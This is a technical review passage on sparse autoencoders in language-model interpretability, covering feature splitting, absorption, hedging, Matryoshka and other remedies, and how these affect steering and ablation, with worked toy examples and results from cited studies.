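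In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". If 90% of the tokens that start with either letter form are lower-case, the first feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, for an F1 of about 0.95. Adding the second raises F1 to 1. The measured increases in F1 in clear cases of splitting were between 0.05 and 0.1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, so a lower L0 can divide a concept even if the dictionary stays the same size. The test needs labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters but much harder to get for deception.

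When a larger dictionary splits a feature into narrower ones, the narrow features may be variables the model uses that a small dictionary lacks the capacity to separate. Or they may be combinations of variables, which the larger dictionary learns as single features because training favors activating one feature over two. If the first explanation accounted for every split, a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true list of features.

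In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used SAE stitching to test completeness and meta-SAEs to test atomicity.

### Small dictionaries are incomplete

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from separate features, so an experimenter can take a feature out of one SAE and add it to another. If S is the set of features kept from the small SAE and T the set taken from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

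x̂ = Σ_{i∈S} fᵢdᵢ + Σ_{j∈T} f′ⱼd′ⱼ + b,

where b is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and stitched neighbouring sizes together in three steps:

1. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one. Below 0.7 they called the feature novel, and above 0.7 they called it a reconstruction feature.
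2. They added the novel features to the smaller SAE one at a time. On average, the reconstruction error fell.
3. Adding a reconstruction feature tends to increase the error, because the stitched SAE then represents the same thing twice. They therefore swapped these features in groups, removing the similar features of the smaller SAE as they put in those of the larger.

By the end of step 3, the small SAE has become the large one. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-feature dictionary. Adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so roughly half of the improvement came from information that the small dictionary lacked.

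One novel feature fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature fires than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. Someone searching the smaller dictionary for a feature to steer this phrase would find nothing suitable.

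Different seeds don't explain the gap. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the case for incompleteness rests on the fall in error, which doesn't depend on an exact count of novel features. Even the largest dictionary looked incomplete, since error was still falling (from 1.21 to 1.14) as the size grew from 49,152 to 98,304 features.

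### Large dictionaries contain compounds

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The nine features carry no extra information, but the sparsity penalty favours them because fewer are active at once. Leask and colleagues saw signs of this during stitching, when some features in the larger SAE closely resembled several features in the smaller one.

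To take such compounds apart, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each original direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

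Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-latents and asking it to pick the feature's own label out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be built largely from features that smaller dictionaries already contain.

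The features can largely be broken down into simpler parts, but perhaps not entirely. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a good part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity limit, and the parts it finds may be compounds too. The experiments cover two fairly small models and no dictionary on the scale of the 34-million-feature one that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude.

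If a feature's direction is a weighted sum of parts, steering with that feature adds all the parts in proportion to their weights. Someone who amplifies the Einstein feature to get more physics may also be pushing the model towards Germany and capital E. Leask and colleagues didn't test this by steering, but it follows from the decomposition.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The example of the blue square assumes that every underlying feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some concepts can't be reduced to a single direction. The researchers clustered the features of a GPT-2 SAE and examined what the features in each cluster jointly reconstructed. Some clusters produced circles with the days of the week, the months or the years in order.

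An SAE can represent a circle with many different sets of features. Three features that point at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any point on it with at most two of them active, and so can three features at 60°, 180° and 300°. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two sets have the same error and the same sparsity, yet no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. This is one way that SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same subspace but different individual features. A dictionary with room for seven features could instead give each day of the week its own feature and use one at a time.

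Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional surface on which nearby points have similar meanings. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features spans the space that contains it. It tiles the manifold if each feature covers only one region. In the intermediate case, which they call dilution, many partly redundant features overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

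The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many features it took to rebuild each manifold. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension, which puts these SAEs in the diluted regime. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Steering towards 1987 would probably require turning up both a feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s.

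Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one feature is often brittle because a push along a single direction takes the activation off the curved surface. Their steering experiments move between the average activations for two values of a concept, so they are stronger evidence that the surface exists than that leaving it makes steering brittle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues came closer to testing this explanation in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They moved Llama's activations from one weekday, month, letter or age to another, either in a straight line or along a fitted curve. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the intermediate values in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that aren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the values.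 *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when the concept is a continuous numerical quantity. Both comparisons concern straight lines in general and don't use SAE features.

The curve may be partly an artefact of fitting. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that weekdays in Llama behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's behaviour barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. If the gaps represented times of day, moving halfway to the next day should change the model's predicted hour for a train, but the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

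If Gupta and colleagues are right, a dictionary with one feature per weekday describes the model fairly well, and splitting does no damage in this case. But they point out that weekdays are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Researchers therefore probably need to check for each concept whether splitting breaks up something whole.

### Which member of the family to steer

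If an SAE has separate features for algebra and geometry, ablating the algebra feature leaves geometry untouched. Stopping a model from discussing mathematics would therefore require ablating every related feature, including those nobody has labelled yet. Leask and colleagues ran a related test on their GPT-2 SAEs. They ablated up to 50 features tied to one class of text and checked whether a classifier for that class got worse while classifiers for other classes did not. Scores on this test generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not steadily. The result fits the idea that larger dictionaries split a concept across more features, but it covers only two datasets and doesn't isolate the cause.

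Having several features for one concept is less of a problem when amplifying it, because those features often point in similar directions, so steering along one partly steers along the others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Look Before You Steer* that features with close neighbours should therefore need less steering strength. For each feature they tested, they found the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. Features in crowded neighbourhoods did tend to need less. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at its strongest, in Gemma 2 9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

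This makes a crowded feature easy to steer with but not necessarily precise. Its neighbours help only if they also produce the behaviour the experimenter wants, and Khan and colleagues left the study of unwanted effects for later work. For amplification, it is reasonable to choose the feature in the group whose label best fits the goal, then check what its neighbours do.

The choice of dictionary determines which of a concept's features are available for steering, so dictionary size is part of the intervention. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict from a feature's statistics whether it would steer cleanly, and compared dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features on the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B with the same data. With the smaller dictionary, features predicted to be clean disturbed other features about a quarter less,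 relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to be messy. With the larger one, the predictions still beat simple baselines, but the benefit of using them to choose features was less stable, and it appeared in the consistency of a feature's effect instead of how much the effect spread to other features. A rule for choosing features that works at one dictionary size may therefore need retesting at another.

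A smaller dictionary might also steer better because it has less redundancy. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty improved steering, and they say this is because it eliminated most features, removing directions that would otherwise interfere. But steering with a single feature adds only that feature's direction to the model, so pruning can help only by changing which directions the SAE learns and which of them are left to choose from.

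### Adding the neighbours

If a concept is spread over a family of features, an obvious remedy is to steer with several of them at once. Liu, Wang and Zou tried this in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026). They started from existing methods that steer with a hundred or more features. These methods run examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour through the model, score each feature by how differently it activates on the two, and keep the k features with the highest scores.

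Liu and colleagues show that the highest-ranked features are not the best set for steering. In each of 32 trials, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. Feature splitting may be one reason, since a narrow feature that rarely fires on the example texts gets a low score even if its direction is useful.

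Their method, neighbour-integrated feature selection, starts with a pool of more than k features. It goes down the ranking, adding each feature it accepts as a core feature along with that feature's most similar neighbours from the pool, measured by cosine similarity, until the set has k members. It then multiplies each neighbour's strength by the neighbour's highest similarity to any core feature, so one with a similarity of 0.3 gets 30% of its usual strength.

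They added this step to four selection methods and tested three tasks: handling conflicts between the model's knowledge and the prompt, changing the sentiment of text, and making text less toxic. The table gives the smallest and largest changes in success rate among the four methods, in percentage points.

| Model | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.08 to +1.79 | +1.30 to +3.02 | +1.28 to +4.50 |
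| Gemma 2 2B | +0.30 to +1.19 | +0.57 to +1.99 | +0.02 to +4.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.25 to +1.55 | −0.17 to +2.75 | +0.16 to +0.92 |

The gains are consistent but small. Success rose in 35 of 36 comparisons, and fluency hardly changed. On the two smaller models, the average gain was 1.4 points, and 17 of 24 gains were statistically significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The largest gain was in detoxification on Llama 2 7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%.

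In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool, and success fell by two to six points. Similarity therefore helps identify which features belong together, but it is a crude guide. A core feature for frustration and anger had sensible neighbours, such as profanity, with similarities of only about 0.2. Another core feature, for differing perspectives in relationships, had a neighbour for technical errors in programming with a similarity of 0.44.

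Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem when they took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature and tried to sort the nine back into their groups. Similarity between decoder directions failed, but measures based on which features fire together worked much better. The test was small, but it suggests that firing patterns might find more of the features that a concept is split across than cosine similarity does.

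### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Paulo and Belrose's pragmatic view of unstable features also applies to splitting, because steering doesn't need canonical units. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had found interpretable features but no clear evidence that they were the "true features", and left open whether they were just "a pragmatically useful abstraction". Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split between "l" and "L" a problem, because both features are easy to find and some tasks need the narrower ones.

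As with features that change between seeds, this reply is convincing when someone wants to amplify a behaviour and can measure the result. It is weaker for removing a behaviour, because that requires finding every feature in the family, and no current method can confirm that none are missing.

Choosing a dictionary size by results also means testing sizes again for each new task. When Leask and colleagues used the single best feature as a classifier on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied across datasets with no simple trend. A size that works well for sentiment is only a first guess for toxicity.

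## Why does a feature stay silent when its concept is present?

A feature can miss cases of its concept because a more specific feature has taken over part of its content, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. For example, an SAE may have a feature that fires on words starting with E but doesn't fire on "elephant", because the feature for "elephant" already includes the "starts with E" content. Unlike ordinary splitting, which produces narrower features that are easy to describe, absorption leaves a broad feature with a plausible label and exceptions that can't be predicted from the label.

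### Why training produces gaps

Suppose a model represents "starts with E" as a direction g and "elephant" as a direction s, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Since "elephant" always starts with E, s never appears without g. The activation is g + s on "elephant" and g on other E words.

An SAE with separate features for g and s rebuilds g + s by firing both at 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the elephant feature instead points along (g + s)/√2, it can rebuild the same activation alone by firing at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged feature. An L0 penalty also favours it, since the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

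The general feature now has to be off on "elephant", or the reconstruction would contain g twice. Its encoder can do this by using the direction g − s instead of g. The dot product is then 1 for an ordinary E word and (g − s)·(g + s) = 0 for "elephant". The decoder direction is still g, so the feature adds the right direction when it fires, but it fails to fire on some E words.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove it with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general feature's encoder is g − δs and the specific feature's decoder is s + δg. On "elephant" the general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ:

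(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The expected L1 cost is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ), where p₁₁ is the probability that both directions are present and p₁₀ the probability that only g is. This cost falls steadily as δ rises. In their proof, the merged decoder direction has length greater than one. If we rescale it to length one, the cost on "elephant" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1.

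SAEs trained on artificial data behave as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on data built from four orthogonal directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction appeared only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction stayed silent whenever the specific one was present, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. The same happened in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

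Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general direction varied slightly, the general feature still fired alongside the specific feature, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific direction appeared alone 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 with both directions present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post from the same project, reports that a stronger sparsity penalty stopped this weak firing altogether.

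A strong penalty can remove the specific features instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, in which each member is the sum of a shared parent direction and a private part of length α. With k members active at once, coding each one costs λk under an L0 penalty. Coding only the parent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it is the cheaper of the two when

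λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

Here the general feature remains, but the specific content is lost. They treat this as a different kind of absorption from the gaps Chanin and colleagues measured.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The SAEs came from the full Gemma Scope residual-stream sets with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per SAE. For each letter, they took the feature in each SAE whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, and compared how well the feature and the probe identified the letter.

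No SAE matched the probes. Features from the sparser SAEs had high precision and low recall, while those from denser SAEs had the reverse.

A feature might also miss cases for other reasons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot single out a concept whose cases are surrounded by other things. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive score also stays silent if k others score higher. Neither explains the first-letter results. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which has no such competition, and a linear probe found a better boundary than SAE training did, even though the probe is also limited to a flat one.

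For example, in a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. To test whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active feature and measured the change in the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from the feature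 and ablated what was left, the effect disappeared, so the model was using the small "starts with S" component to identify the first letter.

The low cosine, which makes absorption look minor, also means that absorption adds little to the SAE's L1 penalty. In the elephant example, a cosine of 0.12 means that the word's own content is about 8.3 times as strong as its first-letter content. If the first-letter content has strength 1, a feature for the word alone would have an L1 penalty of 8.3. Including the letter in that feature raises the penalty to √(8.3² + 1), or about 8.36, whereas a separate letter feature would add 1.

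To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the main feature or features for a letter, allowing for ordinary splits.
2. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every active feature. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
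4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones, with no clear pattern across layers. Using a smaller or denser SAE therefore reduces absorption somewhat but doesn't eliminate it, and denser SAEs have less precise features.

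The metric probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed content. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, uses a revised metric that includes partial and shared absorption and works at every layer. Its results confirm both trends. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in all the designs compared, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

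### How a gap affects steering and ablation

The table gives the activation that should remain after each intervention in the toy elephant example when absorption is complete. These values are calculated rather than measured.

| Intervention | Ordinary E word (starts as g) | "Elephant" (starts as g + s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the "starts with E" feature | 0 | g + s |
| Ablate the elephant feature | g | 0 |
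| Add 10 units of the "starts with E" direction | 11g | 11g + s |
| Clamp the "starts with E" feature to 10 | 10g | 11g + s |
| Remove everything along g | 0 | s |

On "elephant", adding the general feature's direction works but ablating the feature does nothing, as with any feature that misses its concept. Absorption also changes the specific feature, because ablating it removes both the animal and the first letter.

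The last row suggests a better way to remove a concept than ablating its feature. An experimenter can measure the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction and subtract it, whether or not the feature fires. In the toy case this removes the letter and leaves the animal, but in a real model it would also remove some of every other concept whose direction overlaps with g.

Gaps also weaken interventions that apply only when a feature fires. Karvonen and colleagues test whether an SAE can make a model forget dangerous biology by clamping the relevant features to negative values whenever they activate. The clamp would miss any token on which a feature has been absorbed.

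The evidence for these predictions is mostly indirect. The "short" case supports the second row, since ablating the specific feature left the model unable to identify the first letter. It also shows that the gap in the first row matters, because the model was still using the first letter while the general feature was silent. But the case covers only one token, and the test measured only the effect on spelling.

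Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B gave as its answer. They set the feature for the true letter to zero and set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the edit replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. It also worked better with the smaller dictionaries, which have less absorption. One would expect both results if absorption protects some words from the edit, because the old letter would stay in the activation and compete with the new one. Chanin and colleagues did not report whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

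*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, found a similar contrast between removing and adding features. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. They steered along feature directions instead, because this works even when several features carry the same content. They attribute the weak effect of ablation to splitting and redundancy in general, so the finding is consistent with absorption but doesn't show that absorption is the cause.

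Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that adding the direction for a category in Pythia 160M raised the model's score for that category, and subtracting it lowered the score. Adding the direction for a member of the category had the same median effect as adding the category's own direction. This is some evidence that steering with a specific feature can also push the model towards the general concept, as would happen if the elephant direction contained some of g.

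A direct test would be to find tokens with known absorption, then ablate the general feature and add its direction on those same tokens. None of these studies ran this test. It would take fairly little work, because the first-letter task already provides the tokens and the probes.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy changes the training objective so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. The smallest might use the first 2,048 features, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to rebuild the activation without the features outside it. Leaving out a term that revives dead features, the loss is

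L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over the nested sizes.

Suppose the "starts with E" feature is in the smallest dictionary and the elephant feature is in a larger one. If the general feature fires on "elephant", the smallest dictionary reconstructs g but misses s, so its squared error is 1. If the general feature stays silent, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither, and its error is 2. Staying silent now adds 1 to the error, which outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the pressure for sparsity is very strong.

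By the same reasoning, the protection disappears if both features are in the smallest dictionary, because every term of the loss then includes both. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing the nested sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes separate such pairs. Fixed sizes did slightly better on their evaluations.

They compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active per token:

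| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The improvement extends beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general female feature didn't have these gaps.

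Matryoshka SAEs also do better when experimenters remove concepts, which is where gaps should matter most. In one test, a classifier meant to recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender, and the experimenters ablate a few gender features to see whether it gets better at recognising professions. Karvonen and colleagues prefer ablation to steering for such tests because steering a few key features can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, whereas ablation removes the concept only if it covers all of them. Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs on this test and on a related one that checks whether removing one concept leaves others intact. Both tests use classifiers that read the activations, so they don't show how well a Matryoshka SAE controls what a model writes.

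Matryoshka SAEs have moderate drawbacks. Reconstruction is slightly worse, and training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage often vanished above an L0 of 200, and that the gain on the profession test did not appear in Pythia 160M. The small inner dictionaries can also worsen feature hedging, the mixing of correlated underlying features into one direction. For removing a broad concept, though, a Matryoshka SAE seems the better default, since it reduces absorption tenfold and lowers explained variance by only two points.

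### Other remedies

An earlier idea was to force each feature's encoder and decoder to share the same direction. Absorption needs them to differ, since the general feature's encoder points along g − s and its decoder along g. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, this restriction eliminated absorption in the artificial data, but it caused some reconstruction error when the directions overlapped. In the follow-up post *Broken Latents*, SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to have absorption or something like it, and the method failed even on artificial data when the SAE had fewer features than directions to learn.

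*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) rules out the gap by giving each feature below the top level a parent and letting the feature fire only if its parent fires too. If "starts with E" is the parent of "elephant", then "starts with E" must fire whenever "elephant" does. These SAEs match or exceed the best existing designs on absorption. But each feature can have only one parent, and "elephant" belongs under both "animal" and "starts with E". The rule can guarantee that one of these fires with "elephant", but the other depends on the rest of the training objective, which includes a nested reconstruction loss like that of Matryoshka SAEs.

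Two other methods modify ordinary training. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty treating each activation separately, and adds a penalty that encourages the SAE to use the same features for the same content across a batch. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text. Both report less absorption, and *C²R* also reports no loss in reconstruction. Neither has been independently tested as much as Matryoshka SAEs.

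### Finding gaps without labels

Measuring the absorption rate requires labelled examples, which are scarce for concepts such as deception, so researchers would like to use the SAE alone to detect when a feature misses its concept.

One way to detect these silent features is to look for a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. On "elephant", the "starts with E" feature has an activation of zero, but the activation vector still extends one unit along the feature's decoder direction. A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggests ranking texts by each direction and comparing the rankings. But the directions often differ for harmless reasons. An encoder may be tilted away from similar features to avoid confusing them. Neel Nanda's replication of early SAE work found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder. Overlap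 between unrelated directions would also cause false alarms.

Another option is to look for pairs of general and specific features. Under the usual method, one feature counts as the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the tokens where the other fires. Cao and colleagues show that this produces many false pairs. One feature with no apparent meaning fired on about 20% of tokens, so it counted as a parent of many others. A feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words.

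The method has an even more basic flaw, which is that it becomes less likely to find absorption as the absorption gets worse. When a specific feature has fully absorbed a general one, the two never fire together, so the pair scores zero.

Cao and colleagues add a second condition that may be more useful here. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the specific feature fires, and require the decoder directions of both features to align with that probe. The feature's own activity provides the labels, so people don't have to. They use this condition together with the firing condition to confirm true pairs. A pair that passes the probe test but rarely fires together would be a good candidate for absorption, which a person could then check on a handful of examples. However, the alignment may be weak; for "short" it was 0.12, which many unrelated features in a large dictionary could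 reach by chance.

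## Do the features match the model's own, and what is left out?

In artificial data, where researchers can check directly, SAEs often fail to find the features that generated the activations. Nobody has a list of the underlying features in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Trained SAEs do well on the standard tests, but so do some SAEs whose directions are largely random. Every SAE also misses part of each activation, and a concept represented in that part has no feature to steer with.

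### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the underlying features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on the activations, each with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so that its size and sparsity matched the data. Then they compared each underlying feature with the closest decoder direction.

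In the more realistic version of the test, some underlying features were active on about 6% of activations and others on only about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the underlying features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The training loss explains this pattern. If two underlying features are equally strong when active, leaving one of them out adds squared error in proportion to how often it is active. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore leave out the rarer half with almost no increase in error, so it may lack the features needed to control a behaviour that is rare in ordinary text.

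How often a feature occurs only partly explains whether an autoencoder recovers it. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200, although it still explained about 67% of the variance. They suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active features for every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK had no advantage in their later tests on real activations, so they regard its success as an artefact of the simplified data.

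Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the artificial ones were independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial test that includes correlated features and hierarchies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it, TopK again did best. At an L0 of 100, the average cosine similarity between an underlying feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three.

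Artificial data of this kind should be easier for a sparse autoencoder than a language model's activations, because it is built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. But the difficulty also depends on the number of features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 because researchers often build dictionaries of that relative size, though nobody knows the true ratio in a language model.

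Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, got an even starker result with 256 underlying features in 64 dimensions. None of 200 ReLU SAEs recovered all 256, and neither did any of 3,300 more trained with a faster method, though 1,100 of those were too small to do so. In every setting, fewer than 5% of the underlying features had a match on average, by a strict standard of 0.95 cosine similarity. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, and doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

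These SAEs were not very sparse, however. In the 200 main runs, roughly 75 to 120 features were active at once, compared with an average of at most 8 underlying features. An SAE with more active features than the space has dimensions can reconstruct an activation without recovering its underlying features. The result is a good reason not to trust reconstruction alone, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs with a tight limit on L0.

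### Too few features

Korznikov and colleagues could give their SAEs the right size and L0. Nobody knows the right value of either for a real model, and getting either wrong can produce features that blend several concepts.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show what happens when the dictionary is too small. Take the earlier example in which g is the direction for "starts with E", s is the direction for "elephant", and s never appears without g. This time the SAE has only one feature. Suppose that g appears alone on 30% of tokens and together with s on 10%. If the encoder and decoder share the direction

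d = g cos θ + s sin θ,

then the squared error is sin²θ on tokens with g alone and 1 − sin 2θ on tokens with both. The expected error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ).

A feature that points exactly along g (θ = 0) has an expected error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when θ is 17 degrees and the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with g and 0.29 with s. A small tilt towards s adds very little error on tokens with g alone, because sin²θ is tiny when θ is small. It removes much more error on tokens with both g and s, because sin 2θ grows roughly in proportion to θ at small angles. A mixture therefore has a lower expected squared error than a pure g feature whenever s sometimes appears with g.

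This mixing is called feature hedging, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here because the mixed feature fires on exactly the same tokens as a pure one would. Hedging can also happen without a hierarchy. If two underlying features tend to appear together, the SAE mixes them unless the sparsity penalty is strong enough. If they tend not to appear together, the SAE's feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

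Hedging harms steering in a way that absorption doesn't, because it also changes the general feature's decoder direction, the direction that steering adds. In the example, steering with ten units of the feature adds 9.6 units of "starts with E" and 2.9 units of "elephant".

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continuing the training. If the old features had been hedging, some of their content should move to the new ones. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected by chance. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

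In a separate run, the researchers added a single feature, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets. It took the most content from an existing feature for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link style sheets. Before the change, steering with the "rel" feature would also have pushed the model towards style sheets.

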